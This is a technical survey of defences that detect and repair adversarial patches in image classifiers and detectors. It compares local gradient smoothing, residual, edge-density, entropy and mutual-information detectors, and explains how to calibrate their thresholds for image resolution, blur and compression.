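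Naseer and colleagues tested LGS against the attack of Brown and colleagues using 1,000 images, each with a patch of 95 by 95 pixels covering about 10% of the area. They chose images that the undefended classifier labelled a toaster with at least 90% confidence. LGS raised accuracy from 0% to 90.5%, compared with 49.1% for the median filter and 45% for JPEG at quality 30. The 90.5% is well above the classifier's accuracy on ordinary clean images, so the chosen images were probably easier than average. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a sandpiper a toaster with 94% confidence. Its confidence in the correct label was 89% after LGS, 55% after the median filter and 28% after JPEG.

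Naseer and colleagues also timed the defences on all 50,000 images, using Python code on a desktop computer with a quad-core 4.2 GHz processor. Such timings depend heavily on the software libraries used, so an operation count is now a better guide to how much computation LGS needs. For a 299 by 299 image, LGS computes one gradient magnitude for each of the 89,401 pixels, adds up about 190,000 values across the 841 windows, and then multiplies each colour value once. The work grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and sharing sums between overlapping windows can reduce it.

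### How well the results carry over

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) reproduced the main result against attackers unaware of the defence, measuring accuracies of 78%, 75% and 71% for the three LaVAN patch sizes with LGS on Inception v3. They also broke LGS with attacks that took it into account, although it had held up well in an earlier BPDA test.

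In *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing* (2022), Cheng and Wang found that the choice of classifier makes a large difference. They used 5,000 validation images enlarged to 400 by 400 pixels, raised the threshold to 0.2, and placed patches near the top right corner. The patches had the same pixel sizes as before but covered only about 1% to 2.2% of the larger images.

| Classifier and defence | No patch | 42 pixels | 52 pixels | 60 pixels |
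|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, none | 78.70% | 12.36% | 9.96% | 5.92% |
| Inception v3, LGS with $\lambda = 2.3$ | 77.66% | 77.40% | 77.18% | 76.98% |
| VGG16, none | 72.24% | 0.32% | 0.48% | 0.33% |
| VGG16, LGS with $\lambda = 2.3$ | 68.64% | 55.60% | 36.48% | 20.74% |
| VGG16, LGS with $\lambda = 3.5$ | 64.28% | 62.32% | 59.26% | 54.10% |

On Inception v3, LGS worked almost perfectly and lowered accuracy on clean images by only about 1 point. On VGG16 at the same setting, the 60-pixel patch still reduced accuracy to 21%. Cheng and Wang made separate patches for each classifier, which may explain part of the gap. They also observed that, without any defence, Inception v3 resists these attacks better than VGG16.

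LGS has been less effective against other attacks and in other settings. *PatchAttack* (2020) builds patches from pieces of texture and reached its target label in 97.5% of attempts against LGS, using patches that covered 13% of the image on average. In a driving simulator, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) found the smoothing too weak to remove the noise completely. *PatchBlock* (2026) reports 53.86% accuracy under attack with LGS and 68.65% with its own method.

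### Why these accuracies are not detection rates

All of these figures measure how well a classifier or attack did after the repair. For VGG16 and the 60-pixel patch, increasing $\lambda$ from 2.3 to 3.5 raised accuracy from 21% to 54%, although the threshold test flags exactly the same windows at both settings. Accuracy can therefore be low because the repair was weak, even if the flag was correct. A classifier may also keep the right label after LGS has wrongly darkened part of a clean image, so high accuracy doesn't show that the flags were correct.

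The published accuracies give lower bounds on how often LGS flags a window. If no window exceeds the threshold, LGS returns the image unchanged, so the label cannot change. Accuracy on clean images fell by 4.56 points in the original test, so LGS flagged at least one window in at least 4.56% of them, or 2,280 images. Similarly, the 8-point loss on VGG16 with $\lambda = 3.5$ means that LGS flagged a window in at least 8% of images in Cheng and Wang's setup. On the 1,000 images with Adversarial Patch, accuracy rose from zero, and LGS must have flagged a window in at least 90.5% of them.

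The results give no matching upper bounds. They would be the same if LGS had flagged at least one window in every image, clean or attacked, as long as most of the darkening did no harm. The false-positive rate in the original test could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 100%. The 90.5% counts images in which LGS flagged something, which may have included areas outside the patch.

Cheng and Wang provide some evidence that unnecessary repairs are common. They compared 1,000 images before and after LGS using structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, and obtained an average of 0.971. Restricting the repair to areas that also influenced the classifier raised the average to 0.987, which suggests that LGS had been darkening material outside the patch. This variant needs a backward pass through the classifier. They also looked through hundreds of failures of their own variants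 and found that most involved images on which the classifier was already unsure or wrong. On other images, an unnecessary repair could easily have no effect on the accuracy figures.

*Jujutsu* (2021) makes the related objection that natural features can also exceed the fixed thresholds in defences such as LGS, so these defences flag many clean images. This may be tolerable when the defence only repairs the flagged region, since darkening a hedge rarely changes the label. But when a flag stops a vehicle or sends the image to a human reviewer, each false alarm causes an unnecessary stop or review.

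Naseer and colleagues propose a system that detects attacks, then transforms the image and finally classifies it. They assign LGS to the transformation stage. Using its threshold test for detection requires recording the flags on clean and attacked images before any repair.

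## Other local statistics: residuals, edge density, entropy and mutual information

LGS scores each window by the average difference between neighbouring pixels. Other detectors measure what a denoising filter removes, how many edge pixels a window contains, how varied its brightness values are, or how much it has in common with the windows around it. These statistics can reveal some patches that average differences miss, but most need training data, a sample of clean images or more computation.

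### Residuals

A residual is what remains after subtracting a denoised version of an image from the image itself:

$$R(x) = x - g(x)$$

$g$ is the denoising filter. If $g$ replaces each pixel with the mean of its four neighbours, the residual is $-L/4$, where $L$ is the second difference. In the grid used earlier, the noisy pixel of value 220 has neighbours with a mean of 45, so its residual is 175. The pixel beside the sharp edge has a residual of only −22.5.

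A wavelet filter is more selective. It splits the image into coarse averages and details at several scales. In the simplest version, neighbouring pixels with values 100 and 104 become an average of 102 and a detail of 2. The filter shrinks the details that look like noise, mostly the small ones, and rebuilds the image. If it removes this detail, both pixels become 102 and their residuals are −2 and 2. Because the filter works at several scales, the residual can also contain patterns several pixels wide, which produce only small differences between adjacent pixels.

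Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, built a detector on a wavelet filter. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and a VGG-19 classifier that labelled 89.95% of clean test images correctly. The attacker could change one rectangle covering up to 6.25% of the image, or 64 pixels. The detector works as follows:

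1. Filter the image and compute the residual.
2. Pass the residual to a small neural network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which decides whether to flag the image.
3. If the network does not flag the image, compare the classifier's two highest class scores, and flag the image anyway if they differ by less than a margin $\kappa$.

The last step is for very small patches, which may leave almost nothing in the residual. This step needs the classifier's scores, so the complete detector depends on the model.

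The network also needs examples of attacks, so Arvinte and colleagues trained it on successful patches that changed each pixel by at most 8 or 16 brightness levels. They added random noise of up to 3 levels to some of the clean training images so that the network would learn to ignore ordinary noise. When they averaged the residuals of 200 test images, the clean and noisy versions had their highest values near the centre, where objects have most of their edges. In the attacked versions, the patch stood out even when it lay in the centre.

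### Detection rates for faint and strong patches

In the main test, the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the detector. Arvinte and colleagues drew 128 patch positions at random and attacked 256 test images at each. They switched off the confidence check and compared the residual network with two existing methods. One uses only the classifier's confidence, and the other, Local Intrinsic Dimensionality (LID), uses distances to the nearest training examples.

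The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of attacked images.

| Largest change per pixel | Attack success on the classifier | ROC-AUC, residual | ROC-AUC, confidence | ROC-AUC, LID | False-positive rate, residual |
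|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 15.89% | 93.38% | 88.93% | 81.07% | 25.75% |
| 16 levels | 25.55% | 98.20% | 82.78% | 77.37% | 6.67% |
| 64 levels | 62.77% | 99.95% | 60.58% | 63.47% | 0.03% |
| Unlimited | 82.21% | 99.99% | 46.38% | 63.68% | 0.00% |

The network was trained on only the two faintest kinds of patch, yet it worked best on the strongest. Faint patches were harder to detect, but they also fooled the classifier much less often. The confidence method worked worse on stronger patches because they make the classifier more certain of the wrong answer. On patches made with unlimited changes, the confidence method did slightly worse than guessing.

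A different attack, which optimised 6 by 6 pixel patches at 40 positions, gave a similar result. With a margin of $\kappa = 3$, the detector's accuracy was 98.55% for patches without a limit, but 85.62% when the attack also tried to keep the change small.

Arvinte and colleagues expected single-pixel attacks to be hard to detect. They attacked 300 images, trying every wrong label for each, and 300 of the 2,700 attempts succeeded. The residual network alone caught 181 of these (60.33%). With the confidence check at $\kappa = 3$, the detector caught all but two. A single-pixel attack rarely makes the classifier very confident, so the check catches many attacks that the residual network misses.

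### Searching for an undetected position

High average detection rates offer little protection if the attacker can try again. An attacker who suspects that a detector is in use could submit the same picture many times with the patch in different places, for example from several accounts. Arvinte and colleagues simulated this on 200 images with unlimited patches and counted an image as protected only if the attack failed at every position tried.

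Setting $\kappa = 3$ protected only 8% of the images. Raising $\kappa$ to 8 protected about half, but the detector then flagged 17% of clean images because the classifier is often unsure about them too.

This result is compatible with the near-perfect ROC-AUC, because even a small miss rate adds up over repeated attempts. If a detector misses one patch in 20 and the misses are independent, the chance that it catches all of 50 attempts is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Real misses are not independent, since some images are easier to attack than others, so this figure is only a rough illustration.

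### Attacks that take the residual into account

Arvinte and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew the filter, the network's weights and the confidence margin. The wavelet filter has no usable derivative, so they used a form of BPDA that computed the true residual on the forward pass and set its derivative to 1 on the backward pass. Replacing the filter with the identity would have made the residual $x - x = 0$ everywhere and given the attacker no gradient. To save time, they ran the filter only at every fifth step.

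| Result against classifier and detector | Change kept small | Unlimited change |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over positions | 22.82% | 32.05% |
| Images with at least one success in 40 positions | 72.65% | 87.8% |

The last figure is close to 100% in the paper's text but 87.8% in its table. The true value is probably higher than 87.8%, because the attack tried only 40 of 676 possible positions, by the paper's count.

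The paper emphasises that the averages are below the unaware attacker's success rates of 50.1% and 46.3%. But those rates count every patch that fooled the classifier, including patches the detector caught. If the detection accuracies above refer to successful attacks, the unaware attacker both fooled the classifier and escaped detection in only about 7% of attempts with small changes and 0.7% of those with unlimited changes. Knowing the detector therefore helped the attacker considerably.

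An attacker with partial knowledge was less successful. Arvinte and colleagues trained a substitute detector on the same data and on the real detector's decisions. The substitute reached 98% accuracy on the validation images. Patches made against it always fooled the classifier, but only 15.22% also got past the real detector.

The patches that evaded the detector in the adaptive test had smoother textures and colour transitions. They also changed the image more, with the average L2 norm of the change rising from 0.247 to 0.3 for the restricted attack and from 0.3 to 0.375 for the unlimited one. All these results come from very small images and one classifier. Larger photographs contain much more natural texture, so the false-positive rates could be quite different.

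### Edge density

Edge density is cheaper and needs no training. An edge detector marks each pixel whose gradient magnitude exceeds a cut-off $\tau$, and the density of a window $W$ is the share of marked pixels:

$$E(W) = \frac{1}{|W|} \sum_{(i,j) \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|\nabla I(i,j)| > \tau\,\right]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A jump of 250 levels counts the same as one of 50, provided both exceed $\tau$, so a few very steep pixels cannot dominate the result. A straight edge one pixel wide gives a 15 by 15 window a density of 6.7%, however far its jump exceeds $\tau$. With a fixed $\tau$, the result also doesn't depend on the steepest pixel elsewhere in the image, whereas in LGS it does.

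The drawback of edge density is that the detector needs two thresholds, one for pixels and one for windows, and the pixel threshold $\tau$ can remove a faint texture. If every pixel in a window has a magnitude of 30, the density is 100% at $\tau = 20$ and zero at $\tau = 40$.

Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023), in *Adversarial Patch Detection and Mitigation by Detecting High Entropy Regions*, used edge detection to find patches because patches contain many edges and details. They tested their detector on parts of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and of APRICOT. According to *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024), APRICOT consists of 1,011 photographs of real indoor and outdoor scenes, each containing a printed patch. The patches vary in size, shape, viewing angle and lighting, which makes APRICOT a harder test than images with patches pasted in digitally.

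Bunzel and colleagues achieved an intersection over union (IoU) of over 88% on samples with a patch. IoU is the area shared by the flagged region and the true patch, divided by the total area the two cover. A flagged square could extend about 3 pixels beyond a 100-by-100-pixel patch on every side and still reach 88%. The method therefore located patches precisely, but testing on patched samples does not measure the false-positive rate on clean images.

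### Entropy

Although Bunzel and colleagues call patches high-entropy regions, edge density and entropy are different quantities. The entropy of a window measures how varied its pixel values are:

$$H(W) = -\sum_{k=0}^{255} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of pixels with brightness $k$, and values with $p_k = 0$ contribute nothing. Entropy is 0 bits if all pixels are equal and 8 bits if all 256 values are equally common. The positions of the pixels make no difference, as these two windows show:

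$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & 100 & 150 & 200 \\ 50 & 100 & 150 & 200 \\ 50 & 100 & 150 & 200 \\ 50 & 100 & 150 & 200 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & 200 & 100 & 150 \\ 150 & 50 & 200 & 100 \\ 50 & 200 & 100 & 150 \\ 150 & 50 & 200 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both windows contain four distinct values, each occurring four times, so both have an entropy of 2 bits. The total variation is 600 for $A$ and 2,500 for $B$. A detector based on differences would therefore score $B$ as much more suspicious than $A$, while one based on entropy would give them the same score.

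Entropy can reveal a patch with many tones that change gradually, even though its neighbouring pixels differ little. It can also wrongly flag an evening sky, which has the same properties. It misses some very rough patterns, such as a black and white checkerboard, where all neighbouring pixels differ as much as possible but the entropy is only 1 bit.

One remedy is to include the neighbours in the count. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) computes the two-dimensional entropy of image blocks, which is usually based on counts of pairs made up of a pixel's value and the average value of its neighbours. The method grows a suspicious region by repeatedly adding the adjacent block with the highest entropy.

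### Jedi

*Jedi* (Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 by 50 pixel crops from photographs and from adversarial patches. Mean entropy was at least about 30% higher in the patches, although the two distributions overlapped slightly. The paper also tracked a patch's entropy while the patch was optimised with the method of Brown and colleagues. The patch started as a uniform square, and its entropy soon passed the average for photographs and ended close to that of random noise.

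Their defence, Jedi, slides a window over the image and keeps the areas where entropy exceeds

$$\mu_{\text{clean}} + (w_{\text{tolerance}} + w_{\text{image}})\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from clean images of the same application. One weight sets how cautious the detector is, and the other adapts the threshold to the current image. Jedi discards scattered areas, which often come from natural edges, and passes the rest to an autoencoder, a neural network trained here to complete partial patch outlines. Jedi then fills the outlined region with colours from its surroundings.

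The table gives the share of patches that each method located with an IoU above 50%.

| Images and attack | Jedi | LGS |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, LaVAN | 87.20% | 44.50% |
| Pascal VOC, Adversarial Patch | 90.71% | 34.30% |
| CASIA, patch against a person detector | 93.49% | 57.25% |
| INRIA, patch against a person detector | 38.80% | 73.11% |

The paper's headline figure of 90% matches the average of the first three rows, while the average of all four is 78%. INRIA contains outdoor scenes with naturally high entropy, and LGS did much better there. The comparison also favours Jedi in one respect, because its autoencoder produces a solid outline, whereas LGS flags separate windows that were not designed to trace a patch exactly.

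Repair mostly followed localisation. Accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 39.26% to 64.34%, compared with 74.10% on clean images. On INRIA, average precision rose only from 12.17% to 28.03%, compared with 53.22% without an attack.

Other groups found much weaker localisation with Jedi. Jing and colleagues counted a patch as found if the flagged region covered at least half of it, and Jedi succeeded 9% to 41% of the time, depending on the patch. They tuned Jedi's settings for some patches because the defaults worked poorly, and they suspect the worst result is due to the difficulty of this tuning. Wang and colleagues measured 38% to 48% for three attacks with ordinary noisy patches. Both groups were promoting competing defences, but both sets of results indicate that Jedi is hard to adapt to new conditions without good statistics on clean images.

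Tarchoun and colleagues also tried to evade their own defence by limiting the patch's entropy. At regular intervals during optimisation, they merged similar colours until the entropy fell below a limit, and kept the version that attacked best each time. Patches with lower entropy limits partly escaped detection, but their success rate against the undefended model fell from 64% to 8%. They conclude that effective patches may need high entropy.

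The experiment supports only a limited conclusion because merging colours one at a time is a crude search. An optimiser restricted to a few well-chosen colours from the start might do better. A patch made this way could still have abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so combining entropy with a difference test would block one obvious way to evade Jedi.

### Mutual information and PatchBlock

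Entropy describes one window in isolation. Mutual information measures how much the values in one area reveal about those in another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(A,B)$$

The last term is the entropy of the pairs of pixel values at the same position in $A$ and $B$. The mutual information is zero if the two areas are independent, and equals the entropy of $B$ if each value in $A$ determines the value in $B$.

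*PatchBlock* uses mutual information in a defence for small devices such as cameras and robots. The defence cuts the image into chunks of 50 by 50 pixels with a moving window and computes the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours. It then looks for unusual chunks with an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that repeatedly split the data in two. An unusual item tends to end up alone after a few splits. Ordinary isolation forests split at random, but this one saves time by choosing splits that separate the values clearly. Finally, the defence replaces each unusual chunk with a simplified version that retains 85% to 90% of its information, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a table of numbers by its main patterns.

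The published algorithm selects $(1-c)n$ of the $n$ chunks. With the recommended $c = 1\%$, it would select 99% of them, although the intention is evidently to select 1%. The listing also passes the chunks themselves to the forest without showing where the mutual information is used.

The table gives the accuracies on ImageNet, measured on random samples of 1,000 images. The attacks took no account of the defence.

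| Attack and classifier | No patch | Patch, no defence | Patch, with PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Patch, VGG-19 | 75.4% | 0.45% | 62.05% |
| Adversarial Patch, ResNet-50 | 79.45% | 3.0% | 68.65% |
| Adversarial Patch, ViT-16 | 83.85% | 0.0% | 77.90% |
| LaVAN, VGG-19 | 75.65% | 0% | 63.9% |
| LaVAN, ResNet-50 | 81.10% | 6.0% | 72.3% |
| LaVAN, ViT-16 | 82.40% | 5.8% | 73.1% |

For person detection, *PatchBlock* reports an improvement from 14.28% to 92.86% on INRIA and from 17.07% to 100% on CASIA. The INRIA figures match 2/14 and 13/14, so the test may have been very small.

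These results again measure localisation and repair together. An earlier defence based on dimensionality reduction reached 66.2% in the paper's comparison on ResNet-50, only 2.45 points less, so the simplification step may account for much of the benefit. The paper claims a minimal loss on clean images, but its tables don't give accuracy on clean images after processing. Because the method selects a fixed share of chunks, it flags something in every image, clean or not, so a detector meant to raise alarms would need an absolute threshold.

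Comparing each chunk only with its neighbours, rather than with the whole image, reduced the time to compute mutual information from about 250 to 60 milliseconds per image on a laptop. The whole defence took about 0.07 seconds on the laptop and 0.32 seconds on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. For the larger images in person detection, the Nano needed about 1.4 seconds. The paper reports 0.317 seconds per image and 15.83 joules per batch for PatchBlock, compared with 1.133 seconds and 48.87 joules for Jedi. In classification, the defence took between 2 and 5.5 times as long as the classifier. The defence runs on the main processor and the classifier on the graphics processor, so they can work in parallel, but the slower one still limits the number of images per second.

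### Why noise has high mutual information

*PatchBlock* finds abnormally high mutual information between neighbouring chunks in patches and attributes it to unusual correlations. A simpler explanation is that a small chunk contains too few pixels for a reliable estimate. Even chunks of independent random noise, whose mutual information should be zero, could then give high values.

With 256 brightness levels, there are 65,536 possible pairs of values, but two chunks of 50 by 50 pixels supply only 2,500 pairs, so almost every pair in the noise occurs just once. Each value in one chunk is therefore paired with only a few values in the other and seems to predict them, although the match is pure chance. Each noisy chunk has an estimated entropy of about 7.93 bits and the pairs have about 11.25 bits, so the estimated mutual information is $7.93 + 7.93 - 11.25 \approx 4.6$ bits instead of zero.

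The next table shows the same calculation for other chunks, assuming every available level is equally common. The true value is zero in every row except the last.

| Chunk and neighbour | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|
| Both with 8 random levels, such as a wall with sensor noise | 0.01 bits |
| Both with 40 random levels | 0.5 bits |
| Noise with 256 levels beside 40 random levels | 2.2 bits |
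| Both with 256 random levels | 4.6 bits |
| Steady ramp, one level per pixel, continuing into the neighbour | 5.6 bits |

Noisy patches are therefore high outliers among ordinary surfaces, mainly because they contain so many different values. In this respect, the statistic behaves much like entropy. The ramp scores even higher because each pixel's value determines its neighbour's, so smooth gradients could cause false alarms.

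The number of brightness levels can reverse the result. If a program groups the 256 levels into 16, only 256 pairs are possible and the noise scores about 0.06 bits. A patch would then score unusually low compared with surfaces whose neighbouring pixels are related. Builders of such a detector have to check whether patches score high or low on examples with the chosen chunk size and grouping.

Published methods often select areas of high mutual information, although the explanations given for them imply that it should be low at a patch. Jing and colleagues argue that a patch shares little information with its surroundings, but their method, PAD, averages each window's mutual information with its four neighbours and keeps the highest values. Wang and colleagues also expect mutual information to drop at the patch, but their method, APEX, keeps high values and increases them further where entropy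 is high. Both methods can still work because the mutual information estimate is high in noisy areas.

Some evidence suggests that mutual information adds to plain differences. Jing and colleagues tested PAD without its other map, which measures how areas react to repeated JPEG compression. With mutual information alone, PAD gave the object detector YOLOv8n a higher average precision than LGS did on four of five patches. On one printed patch, PAD reached 78.6% and LGS 47.5%. The exception was a natural-looking patch, where PAD reached 77.4% and LGS 79.4%. PAD also uses a large segmentation model to trace the outline of each region and then blacks the region out, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to mutual information.

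## Setting the threshold for an image's resolution and scale

A threshold on the differences between neighbouring pixels suits images of one resolution and sharpness. Naseer and colleagues ran all their tests at 299 by 299 pixels, but the same patch can score several times lower in a larger or blurrier image. Before choosing a threshold, anyone building a detector needs to know how each processing step changes these differences.

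### What resizing does to the differences

Enlarging a patch by a factor of $s$ divides its mean neighbour difference by about $s$. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have values of 100 and 160, enlarging the patch by a factor of four with linear interpolation gives 100, 115, 130, 145, 160, so one difference of 60 levels becomes four differences of 15. If the program repeats each pixel four times instead, one neighbouring pair in four differs by 60 and the rest by zero, which also averages 15. For random noise, linear interpolation lowers the mean a little further, to about 12 in this example, because most of the new rows mix two original rows.

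Edges lose much less of their score. A step of 100 levels spread over four pixels still adds up to 100 along each row, so it contributes $100/15 \approx 6.7$ levels to the average of a 15-pixel window both before and after enlargement. A patch texture with a mean difference of 60 drops to the same 6.7 levels at $s = 9$, so the window average can no longer be used to distinguish the patch from an ordinary outline.

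Shrinking an image weakens noise by a different mechanism. If the program replaces each block of $k$ by $k$ pixels with its mean, and the pixels are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the block means have standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{k}$$

Independent values spread evenly between 0 and 255 have a mean horizontal difference of 85 levels. Averaging lowers it to about 42 at $k = 2$, 21 at $k = 4$ and 10 at $k = 8$.

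Some programs shrink an image by keeping every $k$th pixel, which doesn't reduce the noise. This also increases the differences between neighbouring pixels in photographs, because the new neighbours were $k$ pixels apart in the original. In Barthelmé's photograph, the correlation is 0.98 between direct neighbours and 0.93 to 0.96 between pixels four apart, so keeping every fourth pixel multiplies the standard deviation of the differences by 1.4 to 1.9. A threshold chosen for one shrinking method is therefore wrong for the other.

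### Printed patches at different distances

A printed patch consists of small coloured cells, one for each pixel of the attacker's file. When the patch is close to the camera, each cell covers several image pixels, and when it is far away, each image pixel averages several cells. The differences between neighbouring pixels are therefore strongest when a cell is about one image pixel wide, and they weaken as the camera moves nearer or farther away.

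The table shows this for a patch of 160 by 160 random cells printed 1.22 metres (4 feet) wide. It assumes a sharp camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixel widths. A cell is then $11.4/Z$ pixels wide at a distance of $Z$ metres.

| Distance | Patch width in the image | Cell width | Mean neighbour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 610 pixels | 3.8 pixels | 22 levels |
| 11.4 m | 160 pixels | 1 pixel | up to 85 levels |
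| 46 m | 40 pixels | 0.25 pixels | 21 levels |
| 122 m | 15 pixels | 0.09 pixels | 8 levels |

The mean difference between neighbouring pixels is 85 levels only if the cells line up exactly with the camera's pixels. If they are half a cell off in both directions, each pixel mixes four cells and the mean difference drops to about 30.

The print size and the longest distance come from a field test. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed such patches to a Jeep in the Californian desert and filmed it with a drone, mostly from 122 metres (400 feet) up and at 1920 by 1080 pixels. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. But close-up phone pictures of the same prints produced many false detections, so printing had not destroyed the patches' effect.

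Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main cause. They had optimised one patch of 160 by 160 pixels on satellite images in which each pixel represents 30 centimetres of ground, so the digital patch corresponded to a square 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the print. In one digital example, resizing either the patch or the image to 89.5% removed the attack's effect. Training one patch with random resizing between half and double size did not improve the results.

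Other tests found that patches must be large enough in the image to work. According to *TPatch* (2024), very small patches rarely succeed, while patches of 64 by 64 pixels fooled the classifier ResNet-50 almost every time. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) also found larger patches more effective. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches printed 24 centimetres wide and worn by volunteers worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera.

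Missing a distant patch therefore often does little harm, since the patch is also too small to fool the model. Missing a close patch is more serious because an enlarged patch can still fool the model, as the phone pictures showed, even though its neighbouring pixels differ little.

### Blur, sensor noise, sharpening and JPEG

Real cameras also process the image after the sensor captures it. The next table shows how three simple operations affect a weak patch texture (independent values with a standard deviation of 20 levels), a straight edge and a blank wall. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ along rows and then along columns. The sharpening filter uses weights of −¼, 1½ and −¼ along rows only.

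| Processing | Patch texture, mean difference | Edge of 100 levels, steepest difference | Blank wall, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 100 | 0 |
| Blur | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Sharpening | 40 | 150 | 0 |
| Sensor noise with standard deviation 5 | 23 | about 100 | 6 |

Blur removes almost four fifths of the texture's differences but only halves the steepest difference at the edge. The differences across the edge still add up to 100, so blur also makes the window averages for patches and outlines more similar.

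Sensor noise barely affects the patch because independent variations add as squares, so a variation of 20 levels in the patch and 5 in the noise combine to $\sqrt{20^2 + 5^2} \approx 20.6$. Noise affects blank surfaces much more. If the camera sharpens the picture after noise has entered, the wall's mean difference rises from 6 to 10 levels. A threshold that works well in daylight may therefore flag whole walls at night.

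Overexposure can erase the differences between neighbouring pixels, because two pixels that have both reached 255 have a difference of zero. *Breaking the Illusion* reports that its patch became less effective when the image was so bright that pixel values began to clip, so overexposure can weaken both the attack and the evidence for it.

JPEG splits the brightness channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number, so weak patterns disappear. At quality 50, the standard step for the finest pattern is 99. A checkerboard that varies by 100 levels above and below its average survives, but one that varies by 7 levels has a strength of only 46 in the finest pattern, which rounds to zero. Its other patterns also round to zero, so the compressed block is flat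 even though neighbouring pixels originally differed by 14 levels.

Strong patches usually still work after mild compression. In the LaVAN tests by Naseer and colleagues, accuracy with the 42-pixel patch was only 25.69% after JPEG compression at quality 60. A Gaussian blur five pixels wide was much more effective, raising accuracy with the patch to 59.52%. However, accuracy on clean images was 61.75% with the blur, almost 14 points lower than without it.

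Blur can hide a patch from a difference test while making it harmless, at least if the attacker has not prepared for blur. *TPatch* describes patches triggered by a particular image blur, so a defender cannot assume that a blurred patch is harmless.

### How normalisation moves the threshold

LGS rescales each image's gradients by the largest gradient in that image, so its threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a different number of brightness levels in each image. For example, the threshold for a region's mean gradient is 30 levels in an image whose largest gradient is 300, but only 15 levels in an image whose largest gradient is 150.

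Normalising by the maximum compensates for blur or haze that weakens everything in the picture about equally. It also compensates for enlargement of the whole image, which makes the texture and the steepest edge less steep. However, enlargement also widens the edges. An edge that was one pixel wide covers four columns of a window after a fourfold enlargement, which raises its average score from 0.067 to 0.267. In that case LGS is more likely to flag outlines than to miss the patch.

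Dividing every image by the same number avoids this dependence on the strongest edge. If that number is 361, the largest possible forward gradient magnitude, a threshold of 0.1 always means about 36 levels. But the detector then no longer compensates for haze and must be calibrated for each degree of sharpness. Dividing by the 99th percentile of each image's magnitudes would stop one bright reflection from setting the scale, but a noisy patch that covers 2% of the image can fill the top percentile by itself, which would lower its own score.

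Jing and colleagues also found fixed thresholds unreliable because the values in their heat maps depend heavily on image content. Their defence, PAD, sorts each image's heat values and places the threshold at a fixed position in the sorted list. It then removes small spots and fills small gaps with filters whose size depends on the image size. Because this threshold always keeps roughly the same share of the map, a detector that has to recognise clean images needs a further test.

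### Window size and number of windows

A window of 15 by 15 pixels covers 0.25% of a 299 by 299 image but only 0.011% of a 1920 by 1080 video frame. The 42-pixel LaVAN patch covers about 2% of the smaller image. A square patch covering 2% of the video frame is 204 pixels wide, and one window covers only about 0.5% of the patch.

The larger frame also offers more chances for a false alarm. With a new window every 10 pixels, the video frame has $191 \times 107 = 20{,}437$ windows, compared with 841 in the small image. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, limits the combined risk: the chance that at least one window raises an alarm is at most the sum of the windows' individual chances. To keep the alarm rate at or below 1% per image, it is therefore enough to have a per-window rate of

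$$\frac{0.01}{841} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-5} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{0.01}{20{,}437} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{-7}$$

for the two sizes. If a builder keeps the first rate and moves to video frames, the bound on the alarm rate rises from 1% to 24%.

The true fraction of images with a false alarm can be much lower than the union bound because false alarms cluster. A gravel path may trigger 50 neighbouring windows in one picture, which still counts as one flagged image. The fraction equals the union bound only in the worst case, when no two false alarms occur in the same image. Measuring the false-alarm rate per image directly gives a less strict threshold.

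Larger windows are another option for larger frames, because they average out isolated natural details. *Jujutsu* tested this on saliency maps. An averaging square 11 pixels wide left natural features prominent, so the defence detected 93.28% of attacks, fewer than with larger squares. The final width was 51 pixels. A difference map may need another width, since saliency comes from the model and not from neighbouring pixels.

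In the related field of detecting small objects in infrared video, *A high performance approach to detecting small targets* (2020) used a window of 7 by 7 pixels at the original resolution but needed one of 19 by 19 after doubling the image's width and height. The window grew by more than the image did. The threshold also had to rise, because the rule adopted from earlier work marked roughly half of the non-zero pixels as targets.

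A window much larger than the patch weakens the patch's signal. A noisy patch 20 pixels wide fills only 15% of a 51-pixel window, so if the surroundings are flat, the average difference between neighbouring pixels is 85% lower over the window than over the patch alone. The smallest patch the detector has to find therefore limits the window size.

### Calibrating on clean images

A builder can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring scores on clean images from the cameras the detector will be used with. The following procedure uses the highest window score in each image, because that score determines whether the detector raises an alarm.

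1. Fix the processing chain: the resizing method, JPEG quality, difference formula, normalisation and window size.
2. Collect clean images and group them by resolution and type of scene, with enough difficult material such as foliage, gravel, printed text and night scenes.
3. Compute the highest window score in each image.
4. Set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores. For a 1% alarm rate with 1,000 images, that is the score exceeded by only 10 of them.
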